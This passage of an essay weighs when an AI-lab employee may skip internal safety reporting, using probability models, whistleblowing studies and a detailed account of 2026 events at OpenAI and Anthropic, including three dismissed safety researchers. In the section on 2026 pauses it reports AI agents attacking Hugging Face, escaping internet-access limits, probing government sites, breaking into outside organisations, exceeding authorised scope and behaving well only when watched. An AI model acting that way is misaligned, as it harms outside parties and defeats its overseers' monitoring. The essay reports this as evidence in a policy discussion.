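The chance of success that makes another report worthwhile depends on the effort and delay involved, and on the harm done in the meantime. A 2 per cent chance may be worth taking if a researcher can send an email and get an answer the same day, but 10 per cent may be too low if she has to wait a month while a model harms people. Nobody will rule on the chance before she acts, so she has to judge it herself, and it matters how strong her grounds for that judgment must be.

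The most lenient standard is sincere belief, under which an employee only has to honestly think that another report would fail. This suits people who are under pressure and can't investigate their own employer. But it would also excuse someone from reporting further if she has never contacted the compliance team and simply assumes that executives don't care, so more cynical employees would have to do less.

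Near certainty is the strictest standard and gives companies the most protection against careless disclosures. But an employee can rarely be nearly certain without making the report, so the exception would almost never apply. Confident predictions about boards can also be wrong. An OpenAI employee in 2022 might have felt sure that the directors would never dismiss Sam Altman, but they did so the following year.

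A better standard is reasonable belief, which the employee meets if her evidence would persuade an impartial person that another report had no reasonable prospect of success. The SEC uses a similar standard when it lets securities lawyers skip a futile reporting step. The standard is vague, and fair-minded people will sometimes disagree about whether she met it. But others can review her decision afterwards based on what she knew, without having to determine what she privately believed or guess what the company would have done. The standard also requires her to do some basic checking. If she could have found a second recipient by reading the company's policy for five minutes, she can't reasonably claim that nobody would have listened.

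### Evidence about the channel

The strongest evidence is usually how the same recipient handled similar reports. Laplace's rule of succession, from probability theory, gives an employee a rough way to estimate the next report's chances. Suppose she starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If she then learns that *n* similar reports all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). That is 20 per cent after three failures and 10 per cent after eight, so even a fairly bad record leaves some hope. The record she hears about may also be worse than the real one, because colleagues complain about ignored reports more than they talk about successful ones. And a team that ignores complaints about office security may still take a dangerous model seriously.

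A recipient's statement that he will not reconsider is also strong evidence that another report to him would be futile. If the head of safety tells a researcher that the matter is closed and he will not read anything more about it, she need not write to him again. His refusal does not show that the board would also refuse, though, and it is weaker evidence if she later obtains much worse test results that he did not know about when he refused.

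A missed deadline is the strongest evidence that another report would be futile when the company set the deadline, or when the employee gave clear notice that the harm would soon be impossible to prevent. One late reply may only mean that someone was on holiday, so she should send a reminder if there is time. At a company that sets no deadline for responding to safety concerns, such as OpenAI, she will have to ask for one.

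General distrust is much weaker evidence that another report would be futile. Even if an employee is right that her managers care about money, they can still fix a fault that would embarrass them. Disagreement with the company's strategy is also weak evidence, since a chief executive committed to that strategy might still delay a model that failed a test.

An employee who says a further report would be futile should have evidence about the channel that does not depend on her being right about the risk. Otherwise, a company could fairly object that anyone who loses an argument will call the channel futile. She can test her evidence by imagining a colleague who has the same facts but thinks the model is safe. He could agree that nobody answered her for six weeks, or that the head of safety refused to look at new results, but not that the channel must be broken because it rejected a sound concern,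 since he doesn't think the concern is sound.

This requirement will exclude some cases in which the channel is useless, because managers who have already made up their minds can still acknowledge a report on time, hold a meeting and write a polite refusal. The researcher may still find a defect that her colleague would recognise, such as reviewers who never opened the test logs or who answered a question about a different model. If she finds none, she has probably received a considered rejection, which meets the decision test without the futility exception. She then has to ask whether her evidence is still strong enough to justify disclosure after informed people have disagreed with her.

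### Report again or disclose now

Suppose a lab has released a model with a fault that helps criminals defraud people. A researcher has reported it twice to the safety committee and heard nothing. She can go public now, or report to the committee again and go public in two weeks if that fails. All the numbers in this example are illustrative:

- She is 80 per cent confident that the fault is real.
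- A real fault causes $5 million of harm a week until the lab fixes it.
- If she goes public, the lab takes four weeks to fix a real fault.
- If she goes public and is mistaken, she causes $120 million of damage to the lab, its staff and its customers.
- The chance that the committee settles the matter at the end of the two weeks is *p*. It does so by fixing a real fault or by showing her that she is mistaken.

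If she goes public now, the expected harm from the fault is 0.8 × 4 × $5 million, or $16 million. The expected damage from a mistaken disclosure is 0.2 × $120 million, or $24 million, which brings the total to $40 million.

If she reports again first, she adds two weeks of possible harm, at an expected cost of 0.8 × 2 × $5 million, or $8 million. In return, she has a chance *p* of avoiding the $40 million. The expected cost of reporting again, in millions of dollars, is therefore 8 + 40(1 − *p*). The two options cost the same when 40*p* = 8, which makes *p* 20 per cent. She should report again if *p* is higher than that and disclose now if it is lower.

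With other numbers, the break-even probability is still the expected harm during the wait divided by the expected harm from disclosing now.

| Illustrative case | Expected harm during the wait | Expected cost of disclosing now | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $8 million | $40 million | 20% |
| Fault causes $0.5 million of harm a week | $0.8 million | $25.6 million | 3% |
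| Fault causes $50 million of harm a week | $80 million | $184 million | 43% |
| She is only 50% confident | $5 million | $70 million | 7% |
| Committee answers in half a week | $2 million | $40 million | 5% |
| She would go to a regulator, and a mistake would cost $10 million | $8 million | $18 million | 44% |

After two ignored reports, Laplace's rule gives a third a 25 per cent chance of success, so with the original numbers she should try once more. If the committee ignores that report too, the chance falls to 20 per cent, and reporting internally again and going public become equally good options. If she would go to a regulator instead of the public, she should already have gone, because a mistake made in confidence does much less damage, so she has less to gain from another internal check.

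The calculation assumes that going public always gets a real fault fixed and that the committee never talks her out of a sound concern. Another internal report becomes more attractive if disclosure might fail, and less attractive if the committee might mislead her. The calculation also leaves out how either choice could harm her personally. She may be able to avoid the dilemma by writing to the committee and a regulator on the same day, which removes the wait but gives up the chance to settle the matter privately.

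### Research on whether internal reporting works

An employee with little evidence about her own company might look at how internal reports fare elsewhere. The largest study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, the firm that provides Anthropic's reporting tool. Companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits afterwards.

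*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier draft of the two professors' paper, which covered more than 900 companies. They compared companies whose use of the internal reporting system differed by one standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average. The company that used its system more had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 per cent less. The professors found no sign that companies with more internal reports also had more reports to regulators.

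These results suggest, but don't prove, that managers often use what employees tell them. Well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws, and the draft found that companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. Most of the reports also had little in common with a warning about a dangerous AI model. In the published study, Stubben and Welch classed 54.9 per cent as human-resources matters, such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1 per cent as workplace safety concerns. A lab could handle harassment complaints well and still ignore a researcher who wants to delay its most valuable product.

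Researchers seldom get to study internal whistleblowing systems from the inside. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a paper on a laboratory experiment, warns that such systems can create a false impression of compliance at a company where misconduct is common.

Employees' own accounts are less encouraging. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) examined 868 cases from Public Concern at Work, a British charity that ran an advice line for whistleblowers. All 868 callers had raised a concern at least once, 484 at least twice and 142 at least three times. The researchers counted an attempt as effective if the caller said that the wrongdoing had stopped or that they had confidence in an investigation. Where the outcome was known, 16.1 per cent of first attempts and 24.7 per cent of second attempts were effective.

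On its face, this is a reason to keep trying. But many people changed recipients between attempts, and some went outside their organisation. The researchers' figures for each recipient make it possible to separate the two groups:

| Recipient | Effective at first attempt | Effective at second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 10.9% of 349 | 14.0% of 50 |
| Higher management | 20.3% of 153 | 13.3% of 113 |
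| Specialist channel, such as audit or a hotline | 38.1% of 21 | 30.8% of 26 |
| Regulator | 52.6% of 19 | 59.4% of 32 |
| Other outside body, such as a professional association | 64.3% of 14 | 53.1% of 32 |

Across all internal recipients, including formal grievance procedures and the alleged wrongdoers, about 14 per cent of first attempts and 15 per cent of second attempts succeeded. The overall improvement between attempts therefore came almost entirely from people who reported outside the company. This supports an employee who doubts that another internal report will help, although the higher success rates for specialist channels suggest that she should try one before giving up on the company. The specialist-channel rates come from only a few dozen cases, and callers distrusted at least half of the investigations those channels opened.

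She should not take 14 or 15 per cent as the value of *p* in her case. People whose managers promptly fix a problem have little reason to call an advice line, so the sample leaves out many successes, as Vandekerckhove and Phillips acknowledge. They also could not identify callers who were mistaken. If a manager correctly rejected a false alarm, the caller might have reported that nothing was done.

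In *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013), a companion report from the charity and the University of Greenwich, the share of callers who said nothing was done fell from 74 per cent after the first attempt to 63 per cent after the second and 44 per cent after the third. Outside recipients probably explain part of this fall too, and only 71 cases had a known result at the third attempt. The charity says fear that nothing will be done is the most common reason people keep quiet.

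Seven of the eight people who received SEC whistleblower awards in the 2019 financial year had reported their concerns to the company, according to the SEC's *2019 Annual Report* (2019). In the 2021 financial year, about 60 per cent of recipients were current or former insiders. The law firm Jackson Lewis reports that more than 75 per cent of these insiders had raised their concerns internally or knew that people at the company were already aware of the violations. Many had reported internally several times, according to Holland & Knight's *Exponential Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program* (2022).

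These figures show that companies sometimes ignore or reject sound concerns, since the SEC pays only for information that leads to successful enforcement. They don't show how often internal reports fail, because the SEC never sees most of the successes. Suppose 1,000 employees report real frauds internally and their companies stop 950 of them. The other 50 employees go to the SEC and win awards. Every award recipient would have reported internally first, even though internal reporting worked 95 per cent of the time.

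The figures also don't show that insiders always try the company first. The share of successful insiders who had not reported internally rose in 2021, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022). Later changes are harder to follow because the SEC left the share who reported internally out of its 2022 report without explanation, after publishing it every year since 2014 (Platt, *Going Dark(er)*, 2023).

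### Pauses and a shelved release in 2026

Nobody has published comparable figures for frontier AI companies, so an employee has to judge these companies by their public actions. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI said it had needed more time to bring the model up to its safety standards and had temporarily stopped training some systems. An OpenAI employee therefore can't reasonably argue that the company never delays a product for safety.

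It is less clear that OpenAI would pause training because an employee asked. Its first pause followed outside exposure. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

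Accounts differ about what led to a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI cited an agent that had got around limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The known triggers for the pauses at both companies are incidents and test results, some of which outsiders had already exposed. Employees ran the tests and may have argued for the pauses in private, but there is no public evidence that a report through an internal channel caused any pause.

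Many employees doubt that this caution will last. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers and other staff with direct knowledge of the risks feared executives would put profit before safety. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

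The companies replied that they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". After the company's stock market listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised not to speed up training and deployment without enough confidence in their safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026).

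The employees' fears deserve attention because they know the models and the executives far better than outsiders do, but those fears are weak evidence that another internal report would be futile. A prediction that executives will choose profit expresses general distrust, and a debate among colleagues is not a specific report to someone who can act. Two dozen people who share a worry may also have picked it up from one another. If several of them had written to the board about a failed test and received no answer, the case for skipping another internal report would be much stronger. Amodei's promise is weak evidence against futility, because it is easy to make until a safe decision would lose the company money.

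Staff pressure has apparently changed some decisions. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policies.

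The researchers may be right about their influence, but much of this pressure was public and came from some of the most sought-after scientists in the industry. A junior employee who uses the hotline can't assume she would have the same effect. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is stronger evidence about the danger of speaking up than about whether managers would listen.

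In 2026 OpenAI held back a model, Astra, that failed its tests, so a researcher with a new failed test has good reason to report it internally. She has less reason for optimism if she thinks the tests themselves are unreliable. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said in September that models are getting better at working out when people are watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. A model that behaves well only when watched could pass the tests that Astra failed.

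Shelving a release would not resolve every concern either. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. If a researcher asks her lab to stop using a dangerous model internally and it responds by cancelling the public launch, it has not yet answered her request. She should point this out once and give a date by which she needs a reply. If the lab does not reply by then, she will have evidence that the channel is not working, which even a colleague who thinks the model is safe could accept.

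## Retaliation and other dangers of reporting internally

Reporting internally may be too much to ask of an employee even when it has a good chance of fixing the fault. She may lose her job. The people she accuses may also learn of the report before anyone has secured the evidence, which defeats its purpose. Staying anonymous can often reduce the risk to her job, but it doesn't stop the accused from learning of the report.

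### Small teams, lost access and missing evidence

The contents of an anonymous hotline report can reveal who wrote it. If only six people at a lab know that a test failed, and one of them argued about it in a meeting, whoever reads the report will think of her first. A reader who considers her five times as likely to have written it as each of the other five will put the chance that she did at 50 per cent. OpenAI promises not to trace hotline messages through their metadata, but that doesn't stop a reader from guessing in this way. A report that quotes an obscure document also casts suspicion on the few people who opened it.

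An employee who reports a concern internally can make herself harder to identify by leaving out details that only she would know. For instance, she could ask the compliance team to look at all the cyber tests from March without mentioning the run that worried her. But a vaguer report is harder to investigate and easier to dismiss.

If the company does suspect her, it may cut off her access to code, documents and models. There can be good reasons for this during a leak investigation. But without access, she can't repeat her test, answer a reviewer's questions or find out that she was wrong. She should finish any check her job allows before she reports, if the danger can wait.

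People who learn of an accusation can delete messages, agree on a story, or backdate an approval. How much this matters depends on the evidence. If a released model helps with a cyberattack, any competent outsider can reproduce the result, so nobody at the lab can hide it for long. But if a vice president told his staff to skip a test, the only proof may be a few messages on the company's own servers. An employee therefore has a much better case for not raising a concern internally when it involves a decision than when it involves a fault in a public product.

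### What each danger excuses

An employee who fears retaliation should first consider whether she can report anonymously, and then whether she can report to someone who doesn't control her career. She is excused from reporting internally only if neither would protect her and she has specific grounds to expect serious harm. She has such grounds if a manager punished the last person to complain, but a general feeling that the company dislikes critics is not enough.

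She also needs to compare this danger with the danger of going outside, which is often greater. In a 1998 paper, Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus studied 33 whistleblowers who had been fired, and found that those who went outside had suffered more extensive retaliation than those who reported internally. The sample is small and includes only people who lost their jobs, but the result is plausible, partly because a newspaper article prompts a search for its source. Fear of retaliation is therefore a good reason to approach a regulator in confidence, but usually not to approach the press.

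If the danger is that evidence will disappear, the employee may keep the matter from the accused and anyone likely to warn the accused, but she may still have to tell someone else inside. A security officer or an independent director could copy the messages faster than a regulator could, and before anyone asks the vice president about them. She can skip the internal report only if she can't find anyone who has the power to secure the records and no reason to protect him. Even then, the excuse lasts only until an authority has copies, because telling the company would no longer put the evidence at risk.

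| Danger | Does anonymity help? | What she may skip |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation, with many possible authors | Yes | Signing the report |
| Retaliation, with few possible authors | Very little | An internal report that would identify her, if she has specific grounds to expect serious harm |
| Loss of access | Only until someone suspects her | Usually nothing, though she may complete her checks first |
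| Loss of evidence | No | Telling anyone who might warn the accused |

An employee who takes copies home to protect evidence, without getting advice first, takes a risk. The company might dismiss her for mishandling confidential files, whatever it thought of her report, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the files or the report had mattered more in the decision. It is safer for her to note what the records are, where they are and who can see them, and to ask a lawyer what she may keep.

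### Personal cost as a professional duty

A critic could reply that all this lets well-paid professionals off too lightly. Doctors treat infectious patients and structural engineers refuse to sign unsafe drawings, although both can suffer for it. People at AI labs have chosen work they often describe as dangerous to the public, and many have become rich from it. The most important concerns are also the most likely to anger managers, so if fear of retaliation excuses an employee from speaking up, it will excuse her most often when the public most needs her to speak. She may also shift the harm onto others by going outside the lab, since a mistaken disclosure can ruin the reputation of a colleague who could have cleared things up quickly.

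This is a good argument against silence, but a much weaker one for reporting internally *first*. A doctor accepts the risk of infection because treating patients requires it, but she has no duty to accept punishment from a hospital manager for the manager's own convenience. Likewise, an AI researcher's professional duty is mainly to the people the model could hurt. If she can protect them equally well by going to a regulator in confidence, there is no benefit in first exposing herself to an employer who will retaliate. Requiring her to report internally first would also let the company benefit from its own misconduct, because it could punish people for raising concerns and still be entitled to hear every concern first.

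The critic is right about smaller harms. Disagreeing at work can lead to an awkward meeting, a cooler relationship with a manager or a missed invitation to an interesting project, and an employee who wants to avoid all of these will never report anything. Losing a career, or a visa that depends on the job, is much more serious. De George didn't ask engineers to be heroes even to protect the public, so it would be odd to ask it of them to protect the firm's right to hear about a problem first.

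### How often employees suffer retaliation

The best-known synthesis of the research, a 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people in total. It found that features of the workplace seemed to predict retaliation better than the whistleblower's own characteristics did. This is useful to an employee because she can observe how her managers treat critics. The correlations show which factors are associated with retaliation, but they don't measure how often it happens.

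The most commonly cited retaliation rates come from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US organisation that surveys employees about misconduct at work. In its 2013 survey, about a fifth of the American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. The figure was 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020. Some of this nearly fourfold increase may be real, but some probably reflects changes in what employees noticed, what they were willing to call retaliation, or who answered the survey.

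In the British study of 1,000 advice-line cases by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, about 15 per cent of whistleblowers said their employers had dismissed them. Senior people were more likely to lose their jobs than junior ones, perhaps because managers see a senior critic as a greater threat. This complicates Kenyon's view that standing makes it safer to speak. The charity heard mostly from people whose reports had gone badly, so 15 per cent is probably too high for whistleblowers in general.

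Nearly all of this research relies on whistleblowers' own accounts. An employee may blame her report for a bad review she would have got anyway, and she may never learn that she missed a promotion because of the report. To measure the effect of reporting, researchers would need to compare whistleblowers with similar colleagues who saw the same misconduct and kept quiet. If 30 per cent of those who report get a poor review in the following year, and 20 per cent of the quiet colleagues do too, reporting explains only 10 of the 30 percentage points, though everyone who reported and got a poor review might sincerely call it retaliation.

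Retaliation at AI labs is less harmful in some ways than at the workplaces in these surveys, and more harmful in others. A well-known safety researcher can find another job within weeks, but she may lose unvested shares worth more than most people earn in a decade, and access to models she can't study anywhere else.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's oversight bodies, describes their work. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could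 read. Wang helped to lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", later used in a petition to slow AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

On 1 September, the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". The company opened a leak investigation, and its security staff called several employees, including these three, into meetings. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times.

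Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help examine the agents' logs. Some of the researchers had set their messages to him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 pm on the same day and fired them.

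The researchers say they were given reasons only orally and were never told in writing what sensitive information they had mishandled. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary that AIWI's founder wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

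All three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to *The Information*. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending it. He had also kept his managers informed. Wang says the company gave her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, so the executive's messages stayed in the same inbox as hers. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

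OpenAI answered on 9 October with a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They gave no further details, saying that the company generally keeps employment matters private.

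OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason. She also said that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after a leak investigation, that some of them used Signal for work, and that OpenAI had not approved it. They disagree about whether any secret left the company and whether the rules were clear. The researchers' account of the rules is more specific. They say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which was the first of its kind, and that Korbak followed the policies as they stood at the time. OpenAI could answer this by publishing the rule he broke,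 which would reveal nothing about him that he hasn't already discussed. But an employee who knows that the rules are unsettled has reason to be especially careful and to use a channel that the company can inspect.

Disappearing messages make the case harder to resolve. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But once the messages are gone, a company worried about leaks of its model designs cannot check what an employee told an outsider. If the researchers are telling the truth, they have lost the best proof of it. An employee who has permission to talk to an evaluator would do better to keep a complete record on the company's system, even if she dislikes being watched.

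The case is also imperfect evidence about the danger of *internal* reporting, because by everyone's account the investigation was about the researchers' contacts with outsiders. They had also been critical inside the company, where Korbak had complained that METR would not get enough access and Balesni had argued against opaque designs in a Slack channel that included Pachocki.

### The letter to the oversight bodies and the response

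On 8 October the three published their letter, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, but did not ask for their jobs back.

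The dismissed employees had also heard rumours, including one about a board-level memo that someone had shared. They wrote that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they could not respond to what they believed was a mistaken assumption. If the memo contributed to the decision, OpenAI dismissed them without letting them answer one of the charges. The board's committee would be well placed to check, because it could read the investigation file without publishing it.

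OpenAI's leaders said they agreed with the researchers about monitoring and that contracts with outside assessors were on the way. In a post on the dismissals, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said it supported these requests whether or not it meant it. The agreements it signed with four evaluators in November are better evidence. The three had feared that the dismissals would end outside evaluation. The agreements show that it continued, although the evaluators got less access than Altman had pledged.

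On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and requested a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*).

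The lawmakers described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with a safety group. Both OpenAI and the researchers reject this description. OpenAI says it dismissed them for another reason, and the researchers say they were doing their jobs and disclosed nothing confidential. The lawmakers had stronger evidence in a *New York Times* report about two other employees, who had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the lawmakers, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In August, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar without mentioning those warnings.

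On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety and answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. A company spokesman said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major lab faces the same problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If Bonta's account is right, an employee who knows which records exist could help investigators a great deal, but much less after she had lost access to the company.

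### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the "adult mode" executive

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 is more closely connected to an internal report. By his account, he wrote a memo about OpenAI's protection against the theft of its secrets, which he considered very poor. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to board members, and the company formally warned him for it. OpenAI later dismissed him for an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

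Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him that it was firing him instead of warning him again because of the memo. OpenAI said that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they did not lead to his departure. TheZvi finds Aschenbrenner's account credible but notes that it is only his side. If the account is accurate, he both broke a rule and suffered retaliation, because OpenAI punished the breach more harshly on account of the memo. People who argue about whether the stated reason was genuine tend to overlook this possibility.

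Outsiders know less about the vice president working on product policy whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that she doubted OpenAI could keep such material away from teenagers. OpenAI had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called absolutely false. The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

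The fact that she was dismissed after objecting is weak evidence that the objection was the cause. Raising objections is part of policy and safety jobs, so almost anyone dismissed from one will have objected to something beforehand. The stated reason for her dismissal is also unrelated to her objection, unlike in the other cases. To judge whether the two are linked, outsiders would need to see the complaint against her and how OpenAI had handled similar ones.

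### What outsiders can infer

All three people whom OpenAI dismissed in October were prominent advocates of safety. How suspicious this is depends on whom they are compared with. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 are outspoken about safety. If the lab picked three researchers to dismiss at random, the chance that all three would be outspoken is about 1 in 8,500. But a leak investigation that focuses on an outside safety researcher would look at the employees who had been in touch with him. If there were 40 of them and 30 were outspoken, the chance that three picked at random from the 40 would all be outspoken is 41 per cent, so the dismissals would be unremarkable.

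A better comparison is with people who did the same thing but weren't critics. If dozens of OpenAI employees sent disappearing messages about work and only these three lost their jobs, the researchers' suspicion would be hard to dismiss. If OpenAI had previously fired an enthusiastic product manager for the same conduct, its account would be much more believable. California courts ask a similar question. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her firing, the employer must prove that it would have fired her anyway.

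The company's silence proves little. It may be protecting the researchers' privacy, an executive's privacy or its position in a future lawsuit, or it may have nothing convincing to say. thezvi suggests that Aschenbrenner's case may have taught OpenAI to explain less, because the specific reason he says it gave him made the company look worse. That the three say they got nothing in writing is more telling, because OpenAI could have sent each of them a detailed letter privately.

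OpenAI may also have dismissed the three researchers unfairly without plotting against them. Balesni has said that part of him wishes it were "just a badly executed investigation" mixed with paranoia and a lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Frightened security officers who find deleted messages can reach a wrong conclusion without wanting to silence anyone. The public evidence is enough to reasonably doubt that OpenAI treated the three fairly, but not enough to state as fact that it dismissed them for raising concerns.

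### Why colleagues may fall silent anyway

Employees still at the company have to decide whether to report concerns without knowing the true reason for the dismissals. Suppose a researcher used to put her chance of losing her job for reporting a concern at 1 per cent. She still thinks OpenAI's account is probably right, but now gives the critics' version a 30 per cent chance. She puts her risk at 10 per cent if the critics are right and 1 per cent if OpenAI is, so her overall estimate is now 3.7 per cent (0.3 × 10 plus 0.7 × 1). If she would lose $2 million in unvested shares along with her job, her expected loss from reporting has risen from $20,000 to $74,000.

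An unexplained dismissal also deters more kinds of behaviour than an explained one. If OpenAI had announced that it would dismiss anyone who discussed model designs on Signal, a careful employee could have stopped using Signal and kept raising concerns. Because she doesn't know which act led to the dismissals, she may avoid everything the three were known for, including arguing with senior scientists and talking frankly to evaluators. Wang described the message to remaining staff as "you could be next, without being told why" (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

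Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, and colleagues who feel no fear have less reason to contact him. But the fear he describes is unsurprising, and it weakens the company's own channels. An employee who would have told her manager about a failed test may now say nothing, or write to a regulator first because that seems safer.

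General assurances that OpenAI welcomes criticism will do little to reverse this, because a company that punished critics would issue them too. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, and through which channel, would help more, since employees could follow them without deciding whose account of October to believe.
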